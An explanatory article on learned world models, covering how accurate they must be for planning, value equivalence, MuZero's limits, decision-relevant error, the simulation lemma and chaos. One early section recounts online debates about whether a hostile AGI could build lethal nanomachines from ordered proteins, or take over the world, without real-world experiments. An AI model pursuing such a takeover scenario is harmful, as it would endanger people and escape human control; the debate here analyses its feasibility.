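# How accurate a learned world model must be to predict usefully, and where missing data limits it

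## What is a learned world model, and what is the dispute about its accuracy?

A learned world model is a computer program that learns from data to predict how some part of the world will change, usually after someone or something acts on it. Roboticists use such models to try out a movement before a machine makes it, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (World Labs, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, a psychologist who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality.

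Researchers and commentators disagree about how accurate such a model must be before its predictions are worth acting on. Some argue that a rough model is often enough, citing computer graphics and engineering software, where approximations work well. Others agree but reply that good approximations come from plentiful measurements, which nobody has or could collect for many of the things people most want to predict.

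### The parts of a world model

In symbols, a world model is a function *f* that takes the current state *s* and an action *a* and returns a prediction of the next state:

ŝ(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

The state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including every object and its position and velocity. No agent sees all of it. World Labs describes a loop in which an agent acts, the action changes the state, and the agent receives only observations, such as camera frames or sensor readings, which it uses to choose its next action. Many learned models therefore predict the next observation instead of the next state.

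A rubber ball rolls towards the edge of a table. Its state includes its position, speed and spin. A camera frame is an observation, and a single frame does not show how fast the ball is moving. A flick of the finger is an action. Someone could film a thousand such rolls at fifty frames a second, measure the ball's position and speed at each frame, and train a neural network to predict those numbers from the previous ones. The films are the training data. To work out where a new ball will land, the network predicts a fiftieth of a second ahead, takes its own output as the next input, and repeats, producing a chain of predictions called a rollout. A ball that leaves an 80-centimetre table at one metre a second reaches the floor after about 0.4 seconds and lands about 40 centimetres out, so the rollout needs some twenty steps. A prediction's horizon is how far ahead it reaches, in steps or in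 time. If the network slightly overestimates the speed at the start, every later step begins from a wrong speed, and the errors can build on one another, which researchers call compounding error.

If the films show rubber balls rolling at between half a metre and two metres a second, they cover a new rubber ball rolling at one metre a second, even though nobody filmed that particular roll. They do not cover a table-tennis ball in front of an electric fan, because moving air affects that ball a great deal and hardly affects the filmed ones. The table-tennis ball is out of distribution, meaning that it differs from the training cases in a way that matters to the prediction. A green ball would not be out of distribution just because all the filmed balls were red, since colour does not change how a ball falls.

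A programmer could find the landing point without any films by writing a program that calculates it from the law of gravity. Such a program is called a simulator. When a simulator runs too slowly, engineers often train a learned model, called a surrogate, to reproduce its output.

How accurate a model must be depends on its use. A model that reproduced every detail would include the ball's spin, the dent in the carpet and the sound of the bounce. Most scientific models predict only chosen quantities, which here might be the landing point and the time of the fall. Physicists use the term coarse-graining for leaving small scales, fast changes or some variables out of a description.

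A model that only has to support a good decision can be even cruder. If the decision is where to centre a bucket 30 centimetres wide, and the ball will land 40 centimetres from the table, a prediction of 50 centimetres still puts the bucket under the ball. With a prediction of 60 centimetres, the ball misses the bucket, even if the model renders the rest of the scene accurately. In the extreme case, called value equivalence, a model gives every plan the same value as the real environment does, whatever else it gets wrong.

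Much of the public argument about accuracy has run these demands together.

### Exact simulation and the need for experiment

In June 2022, Nikita Sokolsky posted *Contra EY: Can AGI destroy us without trial & error?* on the forum LessWrong in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) Yudkowsky had outlined how a hostile AI might order custom proteins over the internet and use them to build lethal nanomachines. Sokolsky objected that this scenario assumes an AI can get new technology right without trial and error. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a successful aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Sokolsky argued that an AI that needed people to run its experiments would face similar delays.

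The natural way around this objection is to run the experiments in simulation. One reader of the post said the AI would need people to do laboratory experiments for it, at human speed, until its simulations reached some high level of fidelity. This reader thought that level was within reach, because physicists already know the relevant laws and lack only efficient software and enough computing power.

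A commenter, anonymousaisafety, replied, and Sokolsky added the answer to his post. The commenter argued that an AI could replace experiments with perfect simulation only if physical systems were both computable and efficient to compute. Digital computers work in discrete steps while physical quantities seem to vary continuously, the commenter pointed out, and whether a computer could reproduce every physical process is an open question. The commenter allowed that approximating a process might be enough even if exact computation is impossible.

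One argument against efficiency is that for many problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, nobody knows an exact method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. Computer scientists settle for solutions that are good enough, often with no guarantee of how close they are to the best. The other argument is that a simulator of weather or of an electrical circuit divides continuous time into small steps, and shorter steps make it more accurate but slower. Electrical engineers therefore run quick, coarse simulations while they are still changing a design, and save the slow, detailed ones for the most critical parts before manufacture. Anonymousaisafety gave the example of a calculation that Nvidia, the chip maker, had cut from three hours to three seconds with a learned model that was 94% accurate. That helps a great deal in daily work, but an engineer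 would still want the slow version before committing to months of manufacturing.

The part of the argument about hard problems is weaker than it looks. As another commenter noted, results of this kind concern the worst case, and a designer can choose machines that are easy to simulate. The results also mostly concern the search for a best solution. Predicting where a given ball will fall takes twenty short steps, even though finding the best possible table might be very hard. The point about time steps is sounder, but it shows that precision takes more computation, which people will use only when the precision is worth having. Anonymousaisafety did not deny that rough models are useful, and ended the comment by predicting "astonishingly efficient, reasonably good solutions to arbitrary tasks" from AI, together with a continuing need for experiment.

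The most direct reply in the thread argued, without disputing the mathematics, that you do not need to solve every problem. Some systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in starting conditions grow until prediction fails. The commenter wrote that a sensible planner would avoid relying on these systems over long periods, or would keep the ability to make small corrections along the way. With several alternative mechanisms and backup plans, the commenter argued, a 94% success rate on single problems could become a higher rate for the whole plan.

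Simple arithmetic supports this up to a point. If two independent methods each work 94% of the time, at least one of them works 99.6% of the time. But a plan of ten such steps, all required and none with a backup, works only about 54% of the time. The 99.6% figure also assumes that the two methods fail independently. If a planner chose both using the same model, a single gap in the model's training data may ruin both. And the 94% in the Nvidia example was the accuracy of a calculation, not the success rate of a plan. A 6% error in a predicted voltage may be harmless, or it may destroy the board.

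Another reply proposed predicting the range of possible outcomes and then choosing arrangements whose outcomes vary little. A sceptic answered that uncertainty is sometimes too great for this to work, because a modeller who cannot tell which chemical a reaction will produce cannot build a machine from a list of probabilities over all possible chemicals. The sceptic attributed this uncertainty to quantum mechanics, which conventional computers cannot in general simulate efficiently. A commenter who simulates materials for a living agreed that exact calculations are impossibly slow, but said that chemists have several levels of approximation that "work quite well" for different purposes.

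The most concrete suggestion concerned the energy needed to break a bond between two carbon atoms. Suppose this energy varies by 5% either way, for complicated reasons involving the surrounding molecule. A machine that applies 10% more energy than the average would break the bond without a theory of those reasons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same kind of argument in an interview with the journalist Timothy B. Lee for Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023). Bostrom said a smarter designer would see a large space of possible designs and pick one robust to uncertainty, much as a Lego brick clicks into place without anyone measuring it.

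Safety margins are the best answer to the demand for exactness, and bridges rely on them. But a designer who adds 10% has to know that the variation is about 5% and not 50%, and somebody learned that by measuring bonds. The commenter who proposed the margin seems to have seen this, because the same comment adds that an AI could draw on a huge stock of published experiments, which moves the argument from computation to data.

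### Simple rules and scarce facts

In the same essay, published in November 2023 in his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee argued that computers had overtaken people at chess because chess has simple, fixed rules and hides nothing from the players. Inventing a technology or running an organization, he wrote, requires knowledge that people gain slowly, by trying things out. Isaac King, a reader, objected in the comments that there is no sharp line between the two cases. In his view, the real world also follows fairly simple deterministic rules, "called 'physics'", but has vastly more possible moves than chess. Chess already has far too many for a computer to check them all. The program AlphaZero dealt with this by playing against itself and learning which moves were worth examining.

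Lee read this as a proposal to simulate the physical world and train a neural network on the results. A follow-up comment, evidently also by King, describes something closer to a learned world model. King conceded that a program with the laws of physics written into it could not feasibly simulate a human being. He instead proposed a network that trains on the outcomes of many physics and chemistry experiments and learns to predict new ones. He suggested particle colliders and telescopes as sources of data, and he expected that a system able to predict physics would come to predict people too, since people are made of physical parts. Another reader called this an overstretch because predicting how proteins build a single cell was still far out of reach. King also seems to have assumed that a large amount of data would cover what the model needs to predict, but the petabyte a collider produces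 each day includes nothing about how a person will respond when a stranger asks for help.

Lee gave his full answer in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI, most likely in late December 2023. He mentions that he had written about Waymo's low crash rates the week before, apparently in *New data shows Waymo crashes a lot less than human drivers*. The study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, appeared on 20 December.

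Lee conceded to King that a simulation does not have to be perfect, only good enough for skills learned in it to carry over to the real world. OpenAI had trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the hand could then solve a real one, with some caveats. But Lee thought that the difficulty rises steeply as tasks become more complex. Waymo, which runs driverless cars, said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. The cars still struggled with unusual traffic and with police officers directing traffic by hand. Lee observed that these situations are the hardest to simulate, because the simulator would need a model of the officer's mind. He thought the simulated miles were useful because Waymo could check its simulator against the real ones.

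Lee's 2023 claim that simulated practice did not seem to have made Waymo's cars superhuman now looks too pessimistic, at least on crashes. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that over about 50 million driverless miles, the cars were involved in crashes at a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. By the end of 2025 Waymo counted 170.7 million miles without a human driver. These figures do not settle Lee's dispute with King, because the cars also drove many more real miles, and nobody can tell from a crash rate how much of the improvement came from simulation.

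Lee then considered cases with no equivalent of those miles, such as China's leader asking an AI to find the best strategy for invading Taiwan. Simulating millions of soldiers and civilians would be computationally hopeless, but Lee emphasized the missing facts more. The AI would need to know how many troops Taiwan has and where they are, whether its allies have weapons that China does not know about, what morale is like, and whether the American public would support intervention. No AI can work out these facts from first principles, and China cannot stage practice invasions to test its simulator's predictions.

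Two kinds of information are missing in this example. The questions about troops and weapons concern the current state *s*, and even a perfect *f* gives wrong predictions from a wrong starting point. Practice invasions would supply evidence about *f*, which describes how such a war unfolds once it begins. Better spying might fill in the troop numbers, but it would do much less to improve a model of a kind of war that has never happened.

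Lee's other example was a rocket, where accurate simulation seems possible in principle. Engineers cannot simulate a rocket atom by atom, so they have to decide what to leave out, and to decide well they need to know how rockets fail. Fuel may slosh in its tank and push the rocket off course, or somebody may order a part that cannot stand the temperature. Engineers who already knew about such a fault could add it to the simulator, but they could also change the rocket's design to prevent it. If nobody has thought of a fault, engineers will probably neither simulate it nor design against it.

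A similar argument had come up in the comments under Lee's first essay. Somebody asked how a designer could know that the simplifying assumptions were right without running a physical test and comparing. The reply was that the designer could look at past data. Engineers get a new skyscraper right at the first attempt without building trial versions, even when it is unlike any before it, because they have detailed models of how such structures behave. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that every new design needs its own trial and error, but those models rest on a very large record of beams, soils and wind loads. The example shows that old data can stand in for new tests when the new case is made of familiar parts, and a new type of rocket engine may or may not be such a case.

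By the end, the two men disagreed less than their opening statements suggest. In a reply on Understanding AI, a writer who is evidently King said he saw no strong disagreement about what simulation can accomplish. He wrote that a superintelligence would run better simulations than human engineers do, but "will certainly still need external data to inform those simulations". The two still disagreed about how much more it could learn from the same data, and how much power over the world that would give it.

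### Where the argument stands now

Builders of world models now argue mostly about what a model should predict. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, holds that systems designed to predict every detail will fail, because most of the detail is unpredictable and much of it is irrelevant. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed training a network to turn each observation into an abstract summary and to predict only the next summary. For the ball, the summary could include the path of the fall and leave out the fibres of the carpet. The main difficulty is ensuring that the summary keeps what later decisions will need.

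World Labs also rejects visual realism as the goal, but it wants more explicit structure than LeCun does. It sorts current systems by their output. Renderers produce images for people, planners produce actions, and simulators, including learned ones, produce the state of the world, with geometry and physics that other programs can compute on. The buildings in a generated video may look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive between them, so renderers are unsuitable for designing buildings or training robots. A program can use an accurate state to derive both what a scene looks like and what an action will do to it. World Labs has a commercial interest here, since its product Marble generates three-dimensional environments, but it acknowledges that a lack of data is an obstacle. Three-dimensional data with physical annotations are orders of magnitude scarcer than the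 internet video that renderers learn from, and robot demonstrations are also scarce.

The dispute is over two claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. The first is that, for most decisions, a model can be far from exact and still accurate enough that more accuracy would not change the choice. This claim would be weakened if small errors regularly led to bad choices, or if they grew faster than a planner could correct them. The second is that data are the real limit, so models do well where measurements are plentiful and badly where they are missing, and neither faster computers nor known physical laws make up the difference. A model that stayed reliable well outside its training data would count against this claim. Both claims could be true, and Lee, for example, accepts both.

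## Which errors in a model spoil a decision?

Only some prediction errors change a decision, as in the example of the ball and the bucket. Most of the theory about which errors matter comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take.

### Wrong models that give the right values

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value in a state is the total reward an agent can expect by following it from there, with later rewards counting for less. An agent with a world model can calculate this value by looking one step ahead at a time. It starts with a provisional estimate *v* of what each state is worth and replaces it with a new one:

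new v(s) = average of [ r + γ v(s′) ]

Here *r* is the reward for the action that the policy picks in state *s*, *s′* is the state that follows, and γ is a number just below one that discounts future rewards. Repeating this step, called a Bellman update, brings any starting estimate to the policy's true value.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used the Bellman update to define when a wrong model is good enough. Given a set of policies and a set of functions *v*, a model is value equivalent to the environment if the Bellman update for every pairing of a policy with a function gives the same result in both. The model may therefore predict the wrong next state, as long as these results match.

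Suppose a machine has two states, shown by a lamp that is either red or green. Pressing a button always pays one coin, after which the lamp turns red or green with equal probability. If γ is 0.9, pressing the button for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 coins, whatever the lamp's colour. A model that predicts that the lamp always turns green is wrong half the time, but the error doesn't change the value of pressing the button. The update is 1 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 10) = 10 for the real machine and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 in the model.

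The model is no longer value equivalent once the value function depends on the lamp's colour. If a red lamp has value 0 and a green lamp has value 10, the real update is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, but the model still gives 10. Equivalence also depends on the set of policies. If an agent can kick the machine but no policy in the set does so, the model can predict anything about kicks and remain value equivalent.

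Adding policies or functions therefore rules out more wrong models. Grimm and colleagues proved that only a perfect model is left when the sets contain every policy and every function. For a machine with two states, two actions and known rewards, two independent policies and two independent functions are enough to fix every transition probability. Grimm and colleagues also showed that the usual way of training a model, which makes the observed transitions as likely as possible, can miss an available value-equivalent model. A small network that cannot represent everything may use its capacity on details that don't matter to the decision.

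A year later, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the condition, requiring only that the model give each policy in the set its true long-run value. Even when the set includes every policy, many wrong models meet this condition, and a policy that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the real environment. Such models can be completely wrong about features that never affect the reward, such as the background of an image. But if the set leaves out even one policy, and that policy is the only optimal one, the model may lead the agent to a worse one.

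Saleh, Martin and colleagues (2022) argued in *Should Models Be Accurate?* that an accurate model is not always the most useful one. When several states have the same value and lead to the same places, a model that merges them lets an agent correct its value estimates for all of them in one simulated step, while an accurate model needs a step for each. They also trained a model to generate whatever artificial experience made an agent learn fastest in a small grid where the rewards changed every 300 episodes. The agent's value estimates were better than those of an agent that replayed real experience, even when the replay included only transitions that never changed. They tested this in only one environment, though, and the agent estimated values without choosing its actions.

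### MuZero and the policies it never tried

The best-known program of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). Its predecessor, AlphaZero, used the built-in rules of chess to simulate any move exactly, but MuZero had to learn a model to use in their place. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi, and scored 713,387 points in the Atari game Alien, against 6,371 for a human player.

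MuZero's model has three parts. One network turns the observations so far into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. A second takes that state and an action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. A third estimates from an internal state how good the position is and which actions look promising. During training, the program rolls the model forward over a few steps of recorded play and compares the model's predictions with the actual rewards, the actions its search ranked highest and an improved estimate of the position's value. This training doesn't require the internal state to resemble a board or a screen. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under mild assumptions, it also pushes the model towards proper value equivalence.

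In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts the value of different policies. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Even for the policy that had collected the training data, the model's value predictions were accurate only a few steps ahead and got worse over longer horizons. They also checked every possible sequence of four or eight actions from sampled states. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its value. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors in predicting the value of the better policies that the same agents learned later.

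This is a serious weakness in a planning tool, because planning is meant to improve on the current policy. MuZero's search normally concentrates on actions to which its third network gives high probability. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and made the search treat all actions alike, planning with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in the other two games. The same search with the true rules did far better. They concluded that the guidance both saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

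MuZero is therefore weaker evidence for value equivalence than it appears from its scores. It shows that a program can plan well with a model never trained to reproduce the world, but the model was reliable mainly for behaviour close to what the program had already tried. The three test games were small and deterministic, so the results may not carry over unchanged to Go. Later designs have moved part of the way back towards ordinary prediction. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes EfficientZero, a successor that also penalizes the model when its predicted internal state differs from the one computed from the next real observation. He and colleagues suspected that such richer training signals help most when data are scarce, because rewards alone give a model little to learn from.

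### Two models with the same error

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) describes an experiment to measure how much the location of an error matters when its size stays the same. The experiment uses an eight-by-eight grid divided by a wall with one door. An agent starts on the western side, where it must pick up a key before it can open the door and reach a goal on the other side. It has 60 steps, and the best route takes 11 to 13.

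Twelve numbers describe the state. Six affect the decision: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are distractions: a colour that stays fixed for the whole episode, a switch that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two objects that move at random and affect nothing.

The researchers made 48 artificial models by adding random noise to each prediction of the grid's true rules, with one noise level for the six relevant numbers and another for the six irrelevant ones. Seven neural networks trained on recorded moves brought the total to 55. They used the same kind of planner with every model. It searched up to four moves ahead, made the first move of the best plan, observed the real state and searched again.

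They measured each model's error in two ways over ten-step rollouts. Total error is the average squared error over all twelve numbers. Decision-relevant error counts only the six that matter, each weighted by how much changing it alters the state's value. They computed the rank correlation of each measure with planning success, where −1 would mean that a larger error always went with less success. The correlation was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error. Among the 48 artificial models, the correlation for decision-relevant error was −0.98.

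Four of the artificial models show what lies behind these figures:

| Noise added to the true rules | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant numbers only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Irrelevant numbers only, very large | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |

The second and third models differ by about 1% in total error and by 60 percentage points in success. The fourth has about twelve times the total error of the third and succeeds far more often. (The first has some error because nobody can predict a random object.)

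Small errors in the relevant numbers did no harm either. When the noise at each step was a tenth of a cell or less, the planner succeeded 97% of the time, as it did with no noise. Success fell to 85% at a fifth of a cell and 46% at three tenths. The planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest cell before looking up its value, so if the agent is at 3 and the model predicts 3.3, the planner still uses 3. But it rounds a prediction of 3.6 to 4 and looks up the wrong cell's value. Over four steps, independent errors add up to about twice the size of one step's error. With noise of a tenth of a cell, the total exceeds the half cell needed to change the rounded position perhaps one time in eighty. With noise of 0.35 of a cell, it does so nearly half the time.

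The same reasoning holds without a grid. If the best plan is worth 10 and the next best is worth 7, a model's estimate of each can be off by almost 1.5 without changing their order. Greater accuracy would not change the choice, which is why the 10-centimetre error with the bucket did no harm. When two plans are nearly equal in value, a small error can reverse their order, but choosing the worse one loses little value, provided the model has not also overestimated some third, much worse plan.

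### What the gridworld leaves open

Part of the result follows from the design, because the planner used only the six relevant numbers and scored them with an exact table of values, so noise in the other six could not affect a decision. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions depend on decision-relevant state by definition. How poorly total error performed also depends on how much irrelevant noise they chose to add, and at the highest setting that noise outweighs everything else. The experiment proves that total error can mislead badly, but not how often this happens in practice.

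The researchers also knew which numbers were relevant because they had built the world. When they instead estimated relevance from data, their estimate put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error did. Even the small mistake of counting the fixed colour as relevant weakened the correlation among the artificial models from −0.98 to −0.45. The measure is therefore of little use to a modeller who does not already know which numbers matter.

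One of the trained networks had small average errors on all six relevant numbers, but the agent using it never reached the goal. The network had learned from 12,000 random moves, in which the agent hardly ever picked up the key. When the agent picks up the key, the correct value for "carrying" is 1, but the network predicted 0.19. The door opens only above 0.5, so it stayed shut in every plan, and the agent wandered about the western side. An average over thousands of ordinary moves hides an error like this, even if it covers only the relevant numbers. The error came from a gap in the data, and the network needed more examples of the agent picking up the key.

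The network trained only on the relevant numbers had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven compared, but its success rate was 4%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to rollouts that drifted away from the training data, presumably because the network's untrained outputs for the other six numbers became part of its next input. The best network, with a success rate of 79%, was trained with extra weight on the key and door events. Neither measure ranked the seven networks reliably. The sample is small, but trained networks are what people actually use, and for them the case for decision-relevant error is still unproven.

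Wang and colleagues also tested the same two models, one with noise in the colour and one with noise in the flipping switch, on a changed version of the task. This version has two possible goals, and the colour, previously a distraction, now shows which goal is safe and which ends the episode with a penalty. Both models had succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the new one, the model with the noisy colour fell to 82% and the other stayed at 97%, although the noisy-colour model had slightly lower total error. The abstract describes this as a reversal of rankings, which is a little strong for two models that started level. The colour error had been harmless in the original task, but in the new one it led the agent into the hazard in 35 of 240 episodes.

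### Why an agent with many goals needs a better model

An agent that may have to do either task needs a model that gets the colour right. If there are enough different tasks, there may be hardly anything the model can safely ignore. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions, and it need not have been built with a world model. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

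From the choices of any such agent, an outsider can reconstruct the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of the reconstruction is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The method is to offer the agent pairs of mutually exclusive goals and see which one it pursues. Suppose an agent can flip a biased coin, and we ask it to choose between getting at most 30 heads in 100 flips and getting more than 30. Its choice is evidence about the coin's bias, and repeating the offer with thresholds of 40, 50 and 60 narrows the estimate. Longer sequences allow finer comparisons. For a transition with a probability of one half and a failure rate of 10%, the formula allows an error of about 0.25 when *n* is 10 and about 0.024 when *n* is 1,000.

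Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error of the reconstructed model shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

There are two important exceptions. The first is an agent that pursues only immediate goals, which can act optimally without its choices containing any information about the transition probabilities. The second is rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, *n* is 100 and the failure rate is 10%, the formula allows an error of nearly five in a thousand, several times the true probability. An agent can therefore be good at a wide range of goals and know almost nothing about rare events, and the missed key is an example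 of how badly that can turn out.

The theorem is consistent with value equivalence. Grimm and colleagues had already shown that adding policies and functions leaves fewer acceptable models, and Richens and colleagues get a similar result by adding goals. Neither result means that a useful model must be a near-perfect simulator. The theorem fixes the list of states in advance and uses goals general enough to make any transition between those states matter. If the list leaves out carpet fibres, the agent doesn't need to model them. A household robot with a thousand tasks would need to be accurate about far more than a robot with one, but only about things its tasks could involve.

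The proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which real agents do not. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of it. The theorem concerns the information contained in an agent's choices, so it does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. Separately, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) found in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* that a world model can arise in a network that nobody trained to predict the future. They hid the real observations from an agent at some steps, and the network that filled the gaps came to work as a world model.

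Richens and colleagues conclude that if general competence requires an accurate model, an agent can be generally competent only where it can learn one. This is the most important consequence for the wider dispute. Where data are missing, no method of avoiding the model will make an agent reliably succeed at long tasks, and it will have to learn as it goes, at the speed of the real world.

### Scoring the decision itself

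If nobody can list in advance which features matter, we can test a model by using it to make a choice and seeing how well the choice turns out. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, defines a world model's value by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. In practice, models are often judged differently. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) reports that standard scores for how generated video looks correlate only weakly with success at planning.

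*WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka with a leaderboard that opened in July 2026, turns the idea into a multiple-choice test. The model receives a short history of observations and five sequences of actions, four of them similar and one random. It predicts the total reward of each sequence, and a fixed rule picks the one with the highest prediction. Reka has already run all five in the real environment, which is a game or a standard robot simulator. The score, normalized regret, is the reward lost by not picking the best sequence, divided by the difference in reward between the best sequence and the random one.

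In one example, a robot arm has to press a button. The five sequences actually earn 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33 points, with the random sequence last. A model that picks the second best loses 348 of a possible 587 points and scores 0.59, where 0 is perfect. The test needs no list of relevant features, because a feature matters only if getting it wrong changes the choice. It also works for models that produce no images. Because a model can choose correctly by luck, Reka separately measures how far the predicted rewards were from the real ones.

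These scores still depend on the tasks and on the choices offered. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, argue that a model's fidelity has no meaning until someone specifies which policies and outcomes it is for. They also warn that a planner that searches freely through thousands of plans will tend to find the ones the model overrates, so a model that is accurate on average can still fail badly on the plans the planner selects. A test that offers only five sequences can easily miss this problem. Yu and colleagues propose measuring it directly and found that recent work on generative world models rarely does so. WorldModelGym also scores each sequence as a whole, without letting the agent look again and change course, so by Reka's own account it does not capture how a deployed agent would behave over a long task.

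## How fast do errors grow as a model predicts further ahead?

A model that predicts the next step almost correctly can still be badly wrong by the hundredth. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists compounding error among the field's persistent problems. How fast the error grows depends on both the model and the system it predicts.

Suppose a model adds an error of one millimetre at every step, and each step multiplies the existing error by some factor. When a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl, the slope and friction bring nearby paths together, so the factor is below one. If it is 0.9, the total error never exceeds 10 millimetres, however far ahead the model predicts. For a puck sliding on smooth ice, the factor is about one, and the error reaches 100 millimetres after 100 steps. In a pinball machine, where a slightly different bounce sends the ball to a different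 pin, the factor might be two, and the error would exceed a metre after ten steps.

### The simulation lemma

The standard result on how a model's errors affect its estimates of value is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning*. They were designing a program that learns by trial and error, and they needed to know when it had tried an action often enough to trust its own statistics. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the lemma in a form equivalent to this one:

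|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T V_max / (2(1 − γ))

*V* is the value of a fixed policy in the real environment, and *V̂* is its value in the model, starting from the same state. As before, γ is the discount on later rewards. ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for any state. ε_T is the largest error in the predicted transitions for any state, where a state's error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible next state. V_max is the largest value any policy could have, which is 1/(1 − γ) if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

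If a lamp turns green half the time and a model puts the chance at 50.5%, the model is off by 0.005 for green and 0.005 for red, so ε_T is 0.01. With γ at 0.9, rewards up to about ten steps ahead carry most of the weight, and V_max is 10. If the model predicts every reward correctly, the lemma limits its error to at most 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 / 0.2 = 0.45, or 4.5% of V_max. With γ at 0.99, the horizon is about a hundred steps, V_max is 100, and the limit for the same model rises to 49.5, about half of V_max. Reward errors are much less serious, because a 1% error per step remains a 1% error in total at any horizon.

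With γ at 0.999, the lemma allows an error five times as large as V_max, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr explain why. The usual proof lets the model misplace another half per cent of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They kept track of how much of the probability was still in the right place and derived a tighter bound:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

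For the lamp's error this gives 4.3% of V_max at a γ of 0.9, 33% at 0.99 and 83% at 0.999.

Nobody can improve on this bound without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it. In their example, the real environment has two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives no reward, and an agent never leaves the state where it starts. The model wrongly predicts a 0.5% chance, at each step, of moving from the rewarding state to the other. For an agent that starts in the rewarding state, the model predicts only a 61% chance of still being there after 100 steps, when the true figure is 100%.

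This is the worst case because the error is always in the same direction, it costs the whole reward, and the agent can never leave the bad state. If the agent instead had an even chance of returning at each step, the same half per cent error would lower the predicted value by about 1% at a γ of 0.99, not by 33%. Long predictions are therefore most dangerous when mistakes are permanent, as when a robot falls down the stairs. A mediocre model can remain useful over a long horizon if the system recovers by itself.

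The lemma also explains why long horizons need so much data. In the version that Kearns and Singh proved, doubling the horizon requires each predicted probability to be at least four times as accurate. Because error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, their proof requires at least sixteen times as many trials of every action. That many trials is sufficient, but a learner may need far fewer.

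In practice, nobody can measure a model's largest error across all states, especially states missing from the data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the lemma that uses the average error on the training data instead. This version adds a term for how much the policy under evaluation differs from the policy that collected the data, so the guarantee weakens as a plan departs from recorded behaviour. This is consistent with what He and colleagues found when they tested MuZero on actions it seldom chose.

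### Chaos

Chaotic systems set a limit that no improvement in the model can remove. In such a system a small initial error δ grows to about δe^(λt) after a time *t*. The number λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast neighbouring paths separate. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast is useful for a time

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. A temperature forecast that starts with an error of 0.1 degrees reaches an error of 3.2 degrees after five doublings, or ten days. Halving the initial error to 0.05 degrees allows one more doubling, so the error takes two days longer to reach 3.2 degrees, and each further halving adds another two days. Forecasting 20 days ahead instead of ten, with the same final error, would require initial measurements 32 times as accurate.

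This calculation assumes a perfect model, so it applies to exact simulators as well as learned ones. Some learned weather models do not amplify small errors in this way, which is also a fault. The formula holds only while errors are small. Eventually the forecast differs from the real weather about as much as two random days differ from each other, and the error stops growing.

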